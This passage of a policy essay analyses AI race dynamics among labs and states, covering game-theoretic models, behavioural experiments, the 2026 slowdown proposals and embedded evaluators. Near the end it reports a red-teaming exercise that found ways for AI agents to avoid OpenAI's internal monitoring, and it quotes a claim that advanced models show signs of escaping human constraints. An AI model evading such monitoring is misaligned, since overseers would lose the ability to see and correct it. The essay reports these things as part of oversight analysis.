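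In the last row, the leader makes the opposite mistake. It expects a mild rival and picks a safety level of 0.8, and the hostile runner-up wins with a level just under 0.6. The leader's expected payoff is zero, when a correct guess would have given it 0.2. However, the chance of disaster is about half what it would have been with a correct guess. Misplaced suspicion makes everyone much less safe, but because misplaced trust loses the leader the race, a lab has a private reason to lean towards suspicion even where the public would be better off if it leaned towards trust.

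For a leader unsure whether its rival is mild or hostile, a safety level of 0.8 is worth 0.8 if the rival is mild and nothing if it is hostile, while a level of 0.2 is worth 0.2 either way. The leader should therefore choose 0.8 if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the rival is mild. Suspicion lowers safety most when the suspicious lab is also hostile. If the leader's own enmity were only 0.25, it would choose at least 0.8 whatever it believed about the rival, because losing to a fairly careful rival would still be worth about 0.45 to it.

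The two mistakes also differ in how easily the leader can discover them. A trusting leader finds out when the runner-up undercuts it. If it can still react, the two will cut their precautions in turn until the leader reaches 0.2, which brings the risk back to 80%. Once a suspicious leader has chosen 0.2, the runner-up cannot win at any safety level, so the runner-up's behaviour does not reveal that it would have accepted 0.8.

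Overestimating a rival's capability has much the same effect. If the runner-up's enmity is 0.25 and the leader thinks its lead is 0.1 when it is actually 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.8.

### Uncertainty about capability

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the 2016 model as follows. Two states compete, and each one's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level. The chance that state i beats state j is

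**e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))**

where m measures how decisive a lead is. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues described. A low m suits a technology that nobody yet knows how to build, and a high m suits one that improves on an existing design.

Luck usually makes the race safer, because it reduces how much a small cut in precautions raises the chance of winning. Luck also explains why the race in this model is usually safer when information is public. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut their precautions drastically if they are close. The first effect is stronger unless luck matters so little that leads are highly decisive.

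They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. Safety is then partly a public good, which each state would prefer the other to provide.

These results concern what states know about capability. The model gives both states the same known enmity, so it cannot show what happens when one misreads the other's intentions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) suggests why such a misreading could matter. In its model, a state that is behind uses a risky technology before catching up only if the competitors are highly adversarial and the trailing state is fairly capable. If they are only moderately adversarial, it waits. A leader that misjudges its rival's hostility could therefore be wrong about whether the rival will take the risk.

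### Signalling restraint

If misplaced suspicion does so much harm, a well-meaning developer would like to prove its intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for the United States. Patell and Guest suppose that the United States may be about to gain a large enough advantage from AI to threaten other countries' survival, and that a rival might start a war to prevent this.

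In their model, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. The game has three steps:

1. A sends a signal with a cost of m.
2. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c.
3. If there is no war, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V_D to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and costs B an amount V_B that is greater than c.

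Whether the signal reassures B depends on when A incurs the loss m. Under what Patell and Guest call "tying hands", A loses m only if it breaks its promise. If m is at least V_D, even an aggressive A will keep the promise, so B can safely hold back. B still does not know whether A is aggressive, because both types send the same signal.

Getting the two types to behave differently is harder. An aggressive A would normally copy the signal to avoid a war. It declines only if m is at least V_D + c and it would lose at least c by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. If the prize is worth 10 and the loss from war is 3, a penalty of 10 is enough to make an aggressive state keep its promise, but the penalty must be at least 13 to expose it as aggressive.

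In this model, costs that A pays regardless of what it does later, whether at once or in instalments, never reveal whether A is aggressive or restrained. An aggressive state gains more from avoiding the war than a restrained one, so it will pay any cost that a restrained state would. Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits that A gets back if it keeps its word. For instance, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and use them remotely, and it could lose them if it broke its promise.

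The gains from powerful AI could be so large that a penalty that looks enormous today would later seem trivial. A's intentions may also change, through an election or the temptation of power. If a restrained A has a probability p of turning aggressive, B holds back only if p is no more than c/V_B, where c is the harm from war and V_B is B's loss from being exploited. If c is 3 and V_B is 30, B can tolerate a 10% chance that A turns aggressive. If B also thinks A has only a 50% chance of ever gaining the advantage, it can tolerate a 20% chance. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint is easier to demonstrate when the rival is unsure about capabilities as well as intentions.

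They write about states and war, but their point about costs also applies to the two labs at the start of this section. Suppose a lab can persuade its rival to be careful, when otherwise both would race. This raises the lab's payoff from 2 to 4 if it is in the assurance game, and from 2 to 5 if it secretly plans to race. The deceptive lab gains more, so it would accept a larger loss to send a signal, if that loss is the same however the lab behaves afterwards. A penalty of more than 1 for racing after a promise would work better, because it would lower the deceptive lab's payoff from 5 to below 4 and make the promise worth keeping if the rival is careful. A written safety policy creates only a weak penalty of this kind if the lab can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral promise.

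### Experiments with people

All these models assume that players calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

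The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, and companies that tied split the prize. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of the company's choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The maximum risk affected which game people were playing. Suppose each player had to stick with one option for nine rounds, the expected length of the race. With a maximum risk of 60%, the safe option earns about 59 points against a safe rival and the unsafe option about 49. Against an unsafe rival, the safe option earns about 5 and the unsafe option about 27. Each player therefore does best by matching the rival, which makes this an assurance game. With a maximum risk of 10%, the unsafe option is better whatever the rival does. Participants could actually switch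 between rounds, and a single unsafe choice against a consistently safe rival could win the prize at little risk, so the temptation to choose the unsafe option was stronger than these figures suggest.

The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. The main findings come from exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence because the researchers chose what to look for after seeing the data.

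The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Participants whose own last choice had been safe were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had just made one. The odds were about 1.8 times higher (coefficient 0.607). In the type of statistical model the researchers had preregistered, the odds were only about 1.3 times higher (coefficient 0.282), and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was also some evidence that participants who were behind took more risks, but this depended on which other variables the analysis included.

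This fits the assurance game, where expecting a rival to race is a reason to race. But Fernández Domingos and Han did not ask participants what they expected their rivals to do. Someone who copied an unsafe choice may have changed their mind about the rival's intentions, or may have wanted to catch up or retaliate. The researchers warn against concluding from the association that one round's choice caused the next.

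### Experiments with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, humans chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average.

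Groups with similar averages did not always behave similarly. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's next choice from five facts about the game. The rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for humans, 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. The figure for Claude Opus 5, 43%, is misleading because both players in its races almost always chose unsafe development at low risk and almost never at high risk, so a rival's last move mostly indicated the level of risk.

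Language models may also follow such a game poorly. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison, so those models may have understood the game much better. The wording of the prompt also affected the models' choices. Telling a model that it was playing a company whose executive had a high rather than a low tolerance for risk raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results are therefore poor evidence of how an AI system would advise a real lab, since its advice could depend heavily on how the lab described itself.

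### From games to labs

The human experiment makes it more plausible that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another, even among people who do not especially like taking risks. It cannot show how strong the effect is among AI companies. The participants were strangers playing for about ten rounds, and an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it. In the disasters the race models describe, much of the harm falls on others, which weakens the incentive to be careful.

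Participants also saw each other's previous choices, progress and accumulated risk. A lab has to infer most of this from product releases, published test results and rumour, and can get it wrong. An experiment closer to the labs' situation would hide the rival's choices, give participants different descriptions of the rival's intentions, and ask them before each round what they expected the rival to do.

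## Whether labs read their rivals or project onto them

According to the projection critique, labs mistake their own incentives for knowledge about their rivals, and by acting on that mistake they lead their rivals to behave as they expected. A lab with little evidence about a rival may ask what it would do in the rival's place. If it would race, it expects the rival to race, and so it starts racing itself. The rival sees a competitor speeding up and has a reason to hurry too. When it does, the first lab concludes that it was right all along.

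### Where the critique comes from

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, warned against mirror imaging in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He accepted that analysts who cannot find out what a foreign government is thinking may have to imagine themselves in its position, but he thought they should put little confidence in the result. By that standard, a lab may guess at a rival's intentions but should not base its precautions on that guess.

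The political scientist Robert Jervis described a different mistake in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). A government that arms out of fear knows it means no harm and assumes its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the government sees no innocent explanation and concludes that the rival is aggressive. It has projected too little, because it hasn't considered that the rival may be afraid too. A lab makes the same mistake if it blames its own haste on competition but a rival's haste on bad character.

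In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it can discourage cooperation and help start the race.

But a lab can expect its rival to race without projecting. The rival may really be reckless, or every lab may want to slow down and feel unable to do so alone. These cases differ in what would happen if the lab slowed down.

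| Why the lab expects a race | What the rival would do if the lab slowed down | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Possibly slow down too, but the lab has not checked | Finding out |
| Correct reading of a reckless rival | Keep racing | Restraining the rival or staying ahead of it |
| Competitive pressure on everyone | Slow down if it could be sure that others would | An agreement that each side can verify |

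No leading lab has tested how the others would respond if it stopped, so the evidence is indirect. One sign that a lab is projecting is that it cites nothing its rival has done and keeps its belief when new evidence arrives. A correct forecast does not rule out projection, because labs that hire the same people and need the same investors may well behave alike. A lab that assumes its rivals resemble it will therefore often predict them correctly, but it can still be wrong about why they race, and so about whether they would stop.

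### The German atomic bomb

Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022) draws a warning for AI developers from the Second World War. In 1939 the physicist Leó Szilárd feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed to warn President Roosevelt. Szilárd's evidence was that chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. People could also believe that Hitler would use such a weapon without projecting anything onto him.

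In 1942, the German army gave up control of its uranium project because it had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. German scientists carried on with a much smaller programme aimed mainly at a reactor. The Allies got firm evidence of this in November 1944, when an intelligence mission captured scientific papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project was enormous, and it continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the original reason for the work had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. They tested a bomb eight months after the Strasbourg find, and the United States used two against Japan.

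This case supports only part of the critique. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. The failure came later, when learning that Germany was not racing changed almost nothing. The American project did not make Germany race either, since the Germans did not know how far it had got. But it did help start a race with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he urged Stalin to begin work on a bomb.

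Belfield's other example is the "missile gap". Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers thought the Soviets had about 1,000. Satellite photographs showed four, but the United States still went on to deploy about a thousand of its own.

### The letter to Musk

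In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk told them he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly. A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman a letter, which is in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," they wrote. "So do we." Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind, and AGI is AI at least as good as people at most mental tasks. They said it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

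They were negotiating with Musk and judged him by his conduct. He had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but he had also insisted on being chief executive while saying that he hated being one. They offered no comparable evidence about Hassabis, their rival, and judged him by a fear that all of them shared.

The letter does not prove that Musk was projecting, since someone who truly feared Hassabis might want control to stop him. But it undermines the idea that the danger came from DeepMind's peculiar philosophy, because OpenAI had nearly reproduced that danger through ordinary bargaining over shares and board seats. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd "had enough" and discussions were over.

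A few months later, in January 2018, Brockman described the Partnership on AI, an industry body that promotes responsible AI, as "originally created by Demis to steal OpenAI's thunder". He may have been right, but if a lab sees even a rival's cooperative projects as tactics, the rival can do little to reassure it. In the same email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI must not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", but he did not consider whether Hassabis might think the same.

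### China

American labs and officials now say about China much of what OpenAI's founders said about DeepMind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that Altman and Amodei both believe a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

There is good evidence that China wants to be powerful in AI. In October 2018 Xi Jinping ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a trillion-yuan Bank of China investment programme and a report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

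Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a narrower goal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to get there first. They also do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that Chinese strategy prioritizes long-term development. In a 2025 paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that US-associated actors had created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence.

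More recent evidence points to concern about the technology among Chinese officials. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It warned that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. China and the United States have also begun to cooperate a little. Amodei applauds White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

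The evidence undermines confidence that China is already racing to superintelligence, but it doesn't prove that China would hold back if the United States did. A government can fear a technology and still build it, as American labs do, and a secret programme would leave few public traces. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress, and that leaders who wrongly believe they are in an arms race may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely.

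American intentions are easier to document. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Many of those who say that China is racing therefore want to race themselves, which is consistent with projection but also with self-interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how the investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Rendall and colleagues think that some people who promote the story of a Chinese race believe it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. Deliberate exaggeration is not projection, but it could have the same result, because China may feel compelled to race if the United States keeps announcing that it must win. However, Washington has sent mixed signals, since it has also repeatedly loosened its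 controls on selling advanced chips to China.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

The labs' statements about one another became much more specific in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic supported a pause in AI development if "multiple well-resourced labs" near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). It argued that a lab that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI said that week that no single lab should decide the pace of innovation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a position that, like Anthropic's, did not require the lab holding it to slow down.

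In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The signers wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the signers. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

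This is direct evidence against the idea that only one's own lab worries about the danger. It also favours competitive pressure over recklessness as an explanation, at least for the people who signed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge would help in an assurance game, but the statement cannot show that the labs are in one. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a slowdown by everyone to a race by everyone, and could sign just as sincerely. If a rival slowed down and nobody was checking, a lab in an assurance game would slow down too, while a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing.

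Amodei's September essay came closer to testing this, because it included a promise that did not depend on anyone else. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman and Musk backed the call for a slowdown the same day (Murphy, 2026, in *Altman, Musk Back Anthropic's Call to Slow AI Development*), and Altman said that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Hassabis, whose supposed wish for domination had helped to motivate OpenAI, had already publicly supported the ability to slow down, according to a comment that Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist, attached to the July statement. He had therefore publicly expressed much the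 same concern as OpenAI's founders.

Altman's matching promise is slight evidence against projection, because Anthropic acted first and OpenAI, its main rival, followed instead of taking advantage. But evaluators hardly slow a lab down, so there was little advantage to take. Limits on speed still depended on others. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles, though OpenAI did delay its stock market listing while it continued its safety work.

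Altman told Politico in October that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, but should not accept a serious loss of control to AI. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also saw significant differences with Anthropic over regulation. He rejected the argument that AI's danger justifies letting a single lab control it and distribute the benefits. Anthropic replied that its proposed rules covered only the most advanced systems. Judging by these statements, the two companies disagree about misuse and about who should have the technology, but both consider losing control of it unacceptable. Loss of control is the disaster at issue in the 2016 model, and a rival who fears it is less dangerous than one who only wants to win.

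The late-November steps were more concrete. In his second essay, Amodei proposed that the law should make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that even over six generations of models, the 14-day wait would gain only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its competitors do. On 30 November Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. This was a bigger commercial sacrifice, although a lab can keep training models it does not release.

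The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that no one pass a limit without evidence of adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

The labs had kept competing in the meantime. Meta introduced its most capable models in October, and in mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

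### The case for suspicion

A defender of the labs' suspicions can reply that statements are easy to make. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not consider Anthropic's June proposal "a genuine call to slow down" and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). O'Callahan (2026) answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he knows some of the other signers of the July statement and believes they are sincere. That is decent evidence about those individuals, but employees do not control their companies, and a sincere chief executive can still give in to competition.

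OpenAI's conduct since September has also given its rivals reasons for doubt. In October it fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, while OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but a rival that became more suspicious after this would at least be responding to evidence. Anthropic's record is also mixed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage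 and sometimes does not. He also argues that its participation leads others to race to superintelligence.

The defender also argues that overestimating a rival may be the safer error. As in the mistaken-enmity example, this can be safer for the lab but much more dangerous for everyone else. A lab that fears a rival can avoid most of that danger by hiring more people or improving its security instead of cutting its precautions.

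### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators could reduce how much labs have to guess about their rivals. They would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei wants them to check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

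*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes an earlier exercise that suggests what this kind of access can reveal. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. A competitor could hardly have learned any of this from product releases, yet knowing it would have justified some suspicion of OpenAI before the change and some reassurance afterwards.

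Evaluators can observe a lab's conduct but not what it will want next year, and a lab that invited them in voluntarily can ask them to leave. Their findings also have to reach rivals, because a confidential report to the lab's own managers may improve its precautions without changing what anyone else believes about it. If employees fear for their jobs when they talk to outsiders, evaluators will miss things they can't learn from access to the lab's offices and computers.

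In the 2016 model, teams that learn they are almost level have a reason to cut precautions, so evaluators would do best to tell rivals how carefully a lab is working and as little as possible about how close it is to the next advance. Keeping the two kinds of information separate will be hard when enforcing a limit on speed, because that requires measuring progress.

Embedded evaluators are a distant prospect in China. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that intelligence agencies could monitor data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling, and the most important Chinese researchers and organisations. This monitoring could expose a very large programme, but it would measure capability much better than intentions. To learn whether China would slow down if the United States did, the two governments would have to negotiate, starting with limits small enough that neither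 would lose much if the other cheated.
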